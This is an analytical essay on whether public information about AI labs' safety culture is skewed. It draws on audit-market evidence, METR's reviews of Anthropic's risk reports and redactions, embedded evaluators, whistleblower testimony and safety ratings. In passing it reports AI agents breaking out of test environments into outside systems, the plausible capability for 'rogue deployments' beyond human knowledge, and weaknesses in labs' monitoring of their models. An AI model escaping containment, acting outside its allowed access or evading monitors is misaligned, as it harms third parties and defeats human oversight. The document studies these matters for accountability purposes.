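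Researchers also have no equivalent of the repeat checks. They infer audit quality from signs such as unusual accounting choices, which may have honest reasons. Corrections to published accounts are a better sign but are rare. As in the 54% example, an auditor who sells consulting may also discover more and report less, and researchers can observe only the net effect.

Consulting may also harm audits by distracting the auditor. Notre Dame's *Quality suffers for audit offices that emphasize non-audit services, study shows* describes research on corrections between 2005 and 2015. Too much focus on consulting at an audit office could reduce audit quality even for clients who bought none, so comparing one client's fees with another's would miss some of the harm. But journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so Quick and colleagues suspect that published studies overstate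 any link between consulting and worse audits.

### What differs between the markets

In all four markets, the client ordinarily chose and paid the examiner. They differ in how errors come to light:

| Market | When an error comes to light | Who can punish the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution in Gujarat, old rules | Almost never | A regulator that seldom used the reports |
| Car exhausts in New York | Seldom | The state, if it catches the garage |
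| Corporate bonds | When a borrower defaults | Investors, by ignoring the agency's ratings |
| Company accounts | When a company corrects its accounts or fails | Investors, courts and regulators |

Reputation can push an examiner toward leniency or accuracy, depending on whose opinion it needs. A New York driver just wants a certificate, so a garage gains from being known as lenient. A company selling bonds needs investors to believe the rating, which gives it some reason to hire an agency known for accuracy. According to Penn State, three agencies do at least 95% of the corporate bond rating business. Each has a valuable reputation to protect, and some researchers think this keeps them responsible.

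Before the 2008 financial crisis, the big credit rating agencies gave top grades to many mortgage investments that later failed. At least one agency evidently had people who could see the problem. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of its ratings of complex bundles of debt, in which an internal monitoring team judged more accurately than the team responsible for winning business.

A lab with a poor safety culture may go years without a serious accident, so an evaluator who praised it might never lose credibility. In this respect, evaluating safety culture is more like testing car exhausts than auditing company accounts.

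### Questions to ask about any evaluator

A favourable report is informative if a careless firm would have had trouble getting one. The evidence from these markets suggests asking:

1. **Who selects the evaluator?** It should be someone who does not benefit from a good result, and a random draw from a qualified list makes favouritism harder still. If the firm selects, ask which evaluators it has rejected or stopped using.
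2. **Who pays, and for what?** A fixed fee from a common fund is safest. It has to cover the cost of the work, or the evaluator will be tempted to skip some of it, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did.
3. **Who can end the contract?** An evaluator that needs the firm to renew every year risks its income whenever it criticises. A fixed term of several years gives more protection, as long as the firm cannot punish criticism by withdrawing other business.
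4. **Who controls publication?** The evaluator should be able to publish its conclusions without the firm's approval, except for narrowly defined secrets. Readers also need to know about evaluations that produced no report.
5. **Who checks the evaluator?** Someone independent should repeat a random part of the work without warning, and the evaluator should lose money or future work if it was careless or dishonest.

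In Gujarat, auditors sent their findings straight to the regulator, but around 30% of the plants submitted no audit in each year of the trial. Under the old rules, the plants that didn't submit audits seem to have included some especially dirty ones, so even honest audits would have made the industry look cleaner than it was.

Scoring an evaluator out of five would be a mistake, because one bad answer can undo several good ones. Gujarat's old audit system limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant, sent reports directly to the regulator and threatened auditors who cheated with the loss of their licences. These rules didn't help much while plants chose their auditors and nobody repeated the measurements.

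Even an evaluator with good answers to all five questions may not see how a firm normally operates. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the day. A firm can also prepare for interviews about its culture. An evaluator's findings about culture are harder to check than pollution readings, because two competent people can measure the same chimney and get similar numbers but may disagree about whether managers listened to a warning. A firm may also speak more openly to an evaluator it chose and trusts, so strict independence could reduce access.

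A report from an evaluator that does badly on these questions can still be useful, particularly for its criticisms. An auditor in Gujarat that reported a client for exceeding pollution limits risked losing future business and had little reason to invent the violation. Criticism from an evaluator the firm chose is therefore generally stronger evidence than praise from the same evaluator.

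## What outside evaluators found behind the published reports

Nobody can recheck an AI lab's safety claims as easily as Gujarat's engineering colleges rechecked chimney emissions, but METR has several times read both the private and public versions of a lab's document and published its opinion. Comparing the two is the most direct test of a positive skew, because both versions come from the same company and describe the same models. Most of the published comparisons concern Anthropic.

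### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three dangers: misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend; AI that speeds up AI research; and AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also listed ways it could be wrong, for instance if models can tell they are being tested more often than it thinks. Anthropic probably would not have done either if it cared only about its image.

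In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR followed with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

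If the risk is low because the models are weak, it will rise as they improve, unless the safeguards improve too. A job candidate who reads only that the risk is low may attribute this to the company's carefulness when it is really due to the limits of its technology.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. With these examples included, Anthropic's monitoring of its own models looked weaker to METR than it did from the public evidence alone.

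Anthropic need not have intended this. An account of a monitoring failure could help someone evade the monitor, so a careful company has a better reason to withhold its failures than its successes. Suppose a monitor catches 14 of 20 incidents. If the company publishes 12 of the successes but only one of the six failures, the monitor appears to work 92% of the time instead of 70%. Readers would be too optimistic even if every decision to withhold a failure were sensible.

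The finding is limited because Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring themselves. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". A handful of examples can also make a company look worse than it is if the company chose them to illustrate its problems.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The second gap concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public report, the company wrote that AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

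METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was true if the central estimate of 1.97 was right, but a reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below two might reasonably have guessed 1.5. Research that took a year at the old pace would take eight months with a speed-up of 1.5 and about six months with 1.97.

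The difference also bears on Anthropic's own rules, because its safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has greatly accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

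Anthropic could defend its wording as a fair summary of a central estimate that it suspected was too high. The sentence also does not seem to be an attempt to hide the whole problem. When Amodei, the chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in September, he named AI's role in building the next generation of AI as his first concern. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and because rapid progress appeals to investors, it had a commercial reason to exaggerate its speed. Still, the public version was more reassuring about safety than the private one.

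### The evidence Anthropic redacted

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

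Most of the team concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. Part of the evidence was that an index combining many benchmark scores had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

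Readers can examine that part of the argument, but not most of the rest. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

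Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details had commercial value and might help rivals speed up their research. METR did not endorse this reasoning and noted that readers now had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is good in principle, because if the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing information that speeds it up would add to the danger. But withholding that information serves the company's commercial interest equally well, and an outsider can't tell how many of the redactions the stated reason covers.

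It is also unclear whether the redacted evidence would make readers more or less worried. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be hinting that the full case for acceleration was stronger than the case METR could publish. METR itself was more cautious, writing that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too.

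Some of what METR could publish was still new to outsiders. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. That argument no longer worked once METR's chart included unreleased models. An outsider who studied every public release could still have underestimated the pace inside the company.

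### Reviews that found little or no gap

METR's earlier reviews are more favorable to the published documents. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might secretly undermine the company's work. METR found that the redactions were justified on balance and that Anthropic had indicated them accurately.

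In March 2026, Anthropic similarly gave METR five passages that were missing from the public version of a report on the same danger from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR wanted improvements in several areas but thought the evidence was "generally clearly represented" (METR, 2026).

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its published report left out some extracts from the model's reasoning, some context about an interim report, and details of a checklist of assurances. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of these redactions affected its conclusions.

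The broadest case is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test internal models and read non-public material. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted it.

According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evaluation found that the AI agents companies were using internally plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Four competing companies let an outsider publish this alarming finding about their own systems. This may have been easier because the report covered all of them at once and put none at a disadvantage.

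Another public document had a problem, but private evidence wasn't what revealed it. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February report on AI that automates research. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low, partly because of a staff survey about what the model could do. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answers were too coarse, and people tend to judge such things badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

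METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low, but not the argument behind it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests. In this case, someone who knew more than the report contained had better grounds for thinking the risk was low.

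In both cases where the public and private material clearly differed, in October and November 2026, the private material was less reassuring. This fits the claim of a positive skew, but two cases are weak evidence, because both would favour the company a quarter of the time even if each difference were equally likely to go either way.

The cases with clear gaps are the most recent ones. This could be chance, since the later reviews dealt with different subjects. Or labs may have more reason to withhold information as their models become more powerful, because the same facts are worth more to competitors and attackers. In that case, the public record would become less informative as the risks grew.

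Outside evaluators can find this kind of gap only if a lab shows them its private reports. Anthropic has had more of its documents compared in public than its rivals have, so its two gaps are not a sign that its record is more skewed than theirs.

### From risk claims to safety culture

All of these documents are about risk, so they are only weak evidence of culture. METR's 15 interviews in the autumn were about how much AI was speeding up research. For the May report, METR also surveyed 349 technical staff about how they use AI at work, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts. Neither the interviews nor the survey was designed to find out whether managers listen when someone objects to a launch.

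The comparisons give some evidence about behaviour, because safety and reputation conflict in a small way when a company decides how to word an awkward number. In August 2026 someone at Anthropic decided to publish "not yet by a factor of 2" and to keep the sentence about plausibly exceeding it private. Outsiders don't know whether anyone argued for publishing the fuller version.

However, Anthropic repeatedly shared its private reasoning with people who might criticise it, and let them publish their criticism. METR published two versions of its reviews in March and May, one of Anthropic's report as first received and one that took account of the company's planned changes. Readers can therefore see what METR thought of the original text and that Anthropic was prepared to revise it, which few companies in any industry would agree to.

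The weak monitoring is harder to interpret. It might mean that managers gave monitoring too little money or attention, or that monitoring very capable models is difficult and the team is doing as well as anyone could. An outsider can't tell which from METR's review, though an insider would probably know.

Preparing material for outside evaluators can also bring to light incidents that a lab has missed. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company made this incident public on 9 September. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million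 transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

The July statement made Anthropic look slightly better than it should have, but at first this was not a skew in the sense used here, because the company's own staff didn't know about the fourth incident either. Anthropic, not METR, found the incident. Having to prepare material for an outsider was enough to make the company look more thoroughly, and it then published what it found.

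### What a company can block

The value of a review depends partly on what the company could have removed from it. The terms have varied:

| | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Research speed-up, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Internal models and non-public material at four companies | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report at Anthropic |
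| What the company could block | Non-public evidence | Any part of the review, or all of it | Non-public information |
| Redactions | None of importance that METR did not mention | None | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had more control over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues than over the others. The reviewers reported that the company removed nothing and that they made only minor changes in response to its comments, without altering their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but if Anthropic had blocked publication, the public might not have known the review existed. Evaluators may also write more gently about a company that can stop publication, much as OpenAI's former staff may have been careful because of a threat that the company says it never carried out.

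METR had much deeper access for the November work, and Anthropic redacted far more of it. These two facts are probably connected. An evaluator who spends eleven weeks with a company's training data can hardly support a conclusion without mentioning confidential details, while one who reads a single report and writes a short opinion has few to reveal. Better access therefore makes METR's conclusions more reliable but harder for anyone else to check.

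METR addresses this by disclosing that there are redactions. Under the transparency approach it published in October 2026, it may tell readers whether the company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what was removed. This removes much of the advantage a company would get from redacting silently. Readers of the November assessment know that important evidence is missing and can give the findings less weight, which readers of an ordinary company report usually can't do.

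### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Amodei had promised this in September. The company said it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, since some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators will see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. The company wrote that an evaluator should hold no equity in it and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

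The METR team has six people, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic gave them company hardware, desks, and about the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, which is a clear improvement on the terms of the misalignment review.

Embedding evaluators in labs could eventually produce direct evidence about culture. Under Amodei's September plan, embedded evaluators would verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Over months in the building, they may notice whether people follow the written procedure when a launch is late. But they will learn much less if employees are afraid of saying too much to them. That is a real possibility after OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR, who says he was dismissed over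 how he communicated with the evaluators.

### Is METR a meaningful check?

A blogger who writes as SE Gyges thinks the whole arrangement is inadequate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published a month before the embedding began, answers with a flat no and gives four reasons.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have a conflict of interest.

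METR refuses cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges estimates is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million through a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the RAND money for METR, but admits having no proof.

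METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so Gyges doubts that METR could even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. But while a bank can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and it could decline individual requests during the autumn assessment.

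The argument about power is the hardest to answer. METR can publish, but it can't compel Anthropic to hand over a document, delay a launch or fix anything. It could attract a lot of attention by announcing that Anthropic had ended its access, which gives the company a reason to behave well. But that incentive depends on METR being willing to lose the access that this part of its work relies on.

The size of an evaluation team seems to matter less for some questions than for others. The equivalent of two and a half people established that Anthropic's research was speeding up by more than a reader of its public report would have guessed, but a team that small could not watch how hundreds of managers respond to bad news.

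METR's conduct since September counts somewhat against Gyges's argument about friendships and money. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's report far from adequate, or said publicly that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Like a Gujarat auditor's report against a client, such criticism is more credible because METR could lose future access by making it.

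In each of its May, October and November 2026 reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but criticised the argument for it. The simplest explanation is that the risk really was low, and METR gave reasons for thinking so. A sceptic could reply that a lab can tolerate criticism of its reasoning much more easily than a finding that its model is dangerous. The hardest test of METR's independence, a disagreement with a company over the conclusion itself, has yet to come.

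METR's reply to such doubts consists mostly of its disclosures and terms. Its home page says that companies have given it access and tokens, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment and used the tokens mostly to analyse data. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, proposes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, though she was writing in her own name and not answering Gyges. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator wasn't lying, but not that its scientific judgment was sound. Companies would also find it harder to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator.

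If an evaluation meets Cotra's standard, most of Gyges's complaints about friendship matter much less, because readers who can check the evidence have little reason to care who the evaluator's friends are. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to that standard in its August report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By METR's own account, the November assessment fell well short because of the redactions. When readers can't see the evidence, they have to rely on the people who can, so those people's friendships matter a great deal.

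METR's secrecy adds to the difficulty. Its confidentiality policy, which METR (2026) outlined in February, sorts information into six levels and covers its funding and relationships with labs as well as technical secrets. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions are sensible, and labs would share little without them, but they may prevent METR staff with fewer ties to a lab from reviewing the work of colleagues with more.

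The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena the full assessment, and Mowshowitz endorses the idea. Legislators could then compare it with the public version without showing rival labs how to train faster models. A second evaluator could do the same job more routinely. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to others. If one of them repeated a random part of METR's work and published any disagreement, the process would resemble Gujarat's repeat checks, although Anthropic would still have chosen both evaluators.

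## Forces that make the public record more negative

Few people read risk reports. Most know the AI labs through the news, which in the autumn of 2026 was full of former employees warning of human extinction. A reader who believed all of this coverage might well think worse of the labs than their own staff do, even though Anthropic's private material was less reassuring than its public material in both cases where METR found a clear gap.

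### Why bad news travels further

In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Claire Robertson and colleagues measured how negative and positive words in headlines affect clicks. They used records from Upworthy, a website that showed random groups of visitors different headlines for the same story. The records covered about 105,000 versions of stories, with more than 370 million views and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

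One more negative word in a headline would raise the click rate only slightly, from an average of about 1.54% of views to roughly 1.58%. But the experiments only compared headlines for the same story, so they could not measure how editors choose between stories. The preference for bad news is probably much stronger there, since a researcher who quits in alarm gets news coverage and one who stays in her job does not.

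Reporters' choice of whom to cover can reverse a skew. In the earlier example of a lab where 40% of staff were critical, 8 critics and 60 supporters spoke publicly. If reporters cover half of those critics and one in thirty of the supporters, newspaper readers will hear from four critics and two supporters, so 67% of what they hear will be negative. In this example, coverage is more negative than staff opinion if reporters are more than five times as likely to cover a critic as a supporter, which seems plausible.

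People who leave angry also have the most reason to speak. Someone who leaves to start a company or have a child may post a few warm words about her colleagues, but reporters rarely write about it. Similarly, people who reviewed their employers on Glassdoor unprompted were more likely to give extreme ratings than those the site had prompted.

Other people look for damaging material. In October 2025, Ilya Sutskever testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a 52-page memo he had written for the board before it dismissed Altman. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He also testified that he had relied heavily on Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for the memo's contents. OpenAI was unlikely to publish the memo itself, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask Sutskever about safety reviews that went well.

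Campaigners do similar work without subpoenas. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode published nine complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them one by one. They cover matters such as the company's huge deals for computing power, its retreat from promises to pause unilaterally, and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei replied at length, listing things that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting SB 53 and filtering biological questions strictly. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better. He also thought something would be wrong if a company of its size didn't get "harshly criticized basically every day".

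Calvin drew on policies, deals, letters and public remarks. None of his nine complaints is about what happened when someone inside Anthropic objected to a decision, probably because a campaigner outside the company has no good way to find out.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The most widely read criticism of an AI lab came from an employee. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly," according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He accused both of racing to build self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake.

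The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. Within days, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action.

Colleagues still at Anthropic agreed with him under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Joe Benton, a former manager of one of Anthropic's safety teams, then called for more transparency and independent safeguards (The New Indian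 Express, 2026, *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence*).

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. Four days after the resignation, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down (The Straits Times, *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development*, 2026), and Altman and Musk soon said they agreed (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* highlights the warning in Amodei's post that large groups of AI agents, no longer under human control, might seize the internet, perhaps within six months.

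Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, largely shared Coxon's fears, but they disagreed about whether Anthropic should take part in the race at all. Amodei told CNN that if Anthropic moved too slowly, the wrong people would end up controlling the technology. Coxon answered that you shouldn't join a race just because you think it is inevitable. Both remarks appear in 凤凰网's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report.

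Some coverage made Coxon look better informed about Anthropic's safety work than he was. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) introduced him as a "former safety researcher", but he had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Fortune reported in its headline that he had spent three years "at the lab", but he told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months. His motives look better than many critics', because he gave up his Anthropic shares. He still owns equity in Anthropic's rival OpenAI, but he attacked both companies.

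A senior House Democrat who heard the warning told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. If many readers discount dramatic criticism like this, heavy coverage of it will distort their view less than you would expect from the number of articles.

### The race and the working day

On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, also testified, both under subpoena. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, had publicly urged whistleblowers to come forward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send staff after her office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, did not attend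 despite a subpoena.

Menin asked each of the companies' representatives to put a number on the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer said she didn't know, and that a 1% chance of catastrophe would be as unacceptable as a 20% chance. Menin called this "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). Logan Graham of Anthropic welcomed "smart regulation" and spoke of working relentlessly on the science of reducing the risks.

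The former employees made quite different kinds of claims. Those in the table come from Coxon's interview with Axios, his question-and-answer session on X, and Stan's (2026) account of the hearing in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*.

| Claim | Who made it | Subject | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path | Coxon | The race | Nothing available yet |
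| Anthropic's leaders did much to start the latest race towards self-improving AI | Coxon | The race | Dated plans and budgets at several labs |
| He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast competitors | Coxon | Daily practice | Records of launch decisions |
| AI writes most of the labs' code and staff no longer check it very carefully | Coxon | Daily practice | Code-review logs |
| OpenAI took days to find out about its agents' attack on Hugging Face | Kokotajlo | Daily practice | The incident timeline |
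| Google signed a Pentagon deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing his proposed terms | Turner | Daily practice | Dates on emails and the contract |

Coxon's best-known claims are about the AI race, and one of his few claims about daily practice at Anthropic is favourable. He was worried about the future, telling Axios, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Someone who saw only the viral post could easily assume he had already watched Anthropic cut corners.

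Izaguirre's story, which went out on the Associated Press wire, quotes Coxon on extinction and on the labs' "startup mindset" but leaves out his remark about unchecked code. That remark is far less dramatic but much more useful to a safety researcher, because labs may rely on such code to train and monitor their models.

Turner's claim is the most specific. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. Google could confirm or deny the document, the recipient and the sequence of events he described. He had already told the story in an essay in July, so the subpoena only brought it a bigger audience. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face attack, so he can't have seen the company's response first-hand.

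The AI race is partly connected to safety culture, because a company that builds something its own staff think might kill everyone has made a choice between speed and safety at the highest level. But a person's view of whether that choice is justified doesn't settle whether managers at the company listen carefully to objections.

### Leike and the 1,100 signatories

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he criticized the company's daily practice. Leike, who had firsthand knowledge as his team's leader, wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, agreed that the company had "a lot more to do".

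Leike's case is good evidence that specific criticism can become public, and that a chief executive may even concede part of it. But Leike was a well-known scientist who had a job at another lab within weeks, and no junior member of his team became comparably famous for saying the same thing. His thread also gave no figures, so outsiders had to wait for press reports to learn how little computing power the team had allegedly received.

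Employees criticise the AI race far more freely than they criticise their own employers. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed it. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which complained about the signatories' own employers, had 13 signatures, some anonymous.

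The 85-fold difference between the two letters may be partly because the labs had grown a great deal in two years, AI had become more alarming, or the organisers had put very different effort into collecting names. But it also fits a simple explanation. It is much more dangerous for a researcher to say that her manager ignored a particular test result than to say that the whole industry is going too fast. The general criticism does not accuse her manager of anything, and her chief executive may say the same thing in an essay a few weeks later.

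### Incidents the labs announced themselves

Labs also publish bad news about themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. Unless they had no choice, the companies chose to disclose unflattering information that outsiders would not otherwise have had.

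OpenAI probably had little choice about disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, because the company was well known and could have announced the attack itself at any time. California's SB 53 would not have forced a public announcement. It requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, but exempts those reports from public-records requests.

Anthropic had more choice about whether to disclose its incidents. It found them in its own records, and could perhaps have kept quiet if the affected organisations had not traced the break-ins to Claude. But OpenAI's announcement had just given reporters and regulators a reason to ask every lab whether its models had done the same. And if Anthropic's staff had missed the fourth incident again while preparing transcripts for METR, METR might have found it.

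Some disclosures are close to compulsory. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's filing for its share sale warned of "existential risks to humanity". Investors can sue a company that leaves a serious risk out of such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence of the company's candour.

Even a voluntary disclosure can present the facts favorably to the company. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence that its models had misaligned goals. Readers of the letter learned of real break-ins but were given the more reassuring explanation, which Anthropic later walked back.

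These announcements can still make a careful lab look worse than a careless one. Anthropic kept searching its transcripts and got several rounds of bad headlines for what it found, while a lab that never searched would have had nothing to announce. Comparing labs by their number of known incidents therefore puts the ones that search hardest at a disadvantage, and on this point the public record is probably too negative about them.

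### Low marks from outside raters

Independent raters have graded AI companies harshly. In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, no company did better than C+. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the same month, scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A policy that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still have scored only 54%.

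A low mark doesn't mean insiders think badly of a lab. The study took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their rules, and it acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. It also marked down phrases like "we may consider", even if the company always does what it says it may do.

Raters have their own interests. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for slower AI development, which might make it a stricter grader. SaferAI, the non-profit behind the December 2025 study, discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that placed third in the study, ahead of Google DeepMind and Meta.

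The main weakness of such ratings is that they miss whatever the documents leave out. If one lab follows eight of ten good safety practices but has written down only four, and another follows three but has written down seven, scoring the documents will give the first lab 40% and the second 70%, when the true figures are 80% and 30%. The study acknowledges both kinds of error. As an example of poor follow-through, it cites xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests.

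Ratings of this kind also depend on which documents the rater reads. The study gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that counts other evidence such as published research, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Scores also go out of date, as with Anthropic's 34%, which is for a policy of May 2025 that the company replaced nine months later.

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, from 2026, uses a wider range of sources. It gives labs zeros for undisclosed whistleblowing policies, which is sensible if the aim is to encourage disclosure, but makes a secretive lab with a decent policy look worse than it is. The opposite error, making a lab look better than it is, is harder to correct because no lab publishes a list of the warnings its managers overruled, so raters can't take marks off for them.

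### Too harsh on some subjects, too kind on others

The case against a positive skew is strong if "the public record" means newspaper headlines, because resignations, lawsuits, leaked documents and bad grades get far more attention than contented staff. But most of this criticism is about the AI race, the characters of famous executives, or incidents with outside victims. Contracts, career worries and unequal powers of reply mainly suppress criticism that identifies a specific meeting, manager and decision. Heavy negative coverage can therefore coexist with a shortage of this more specific criticism.

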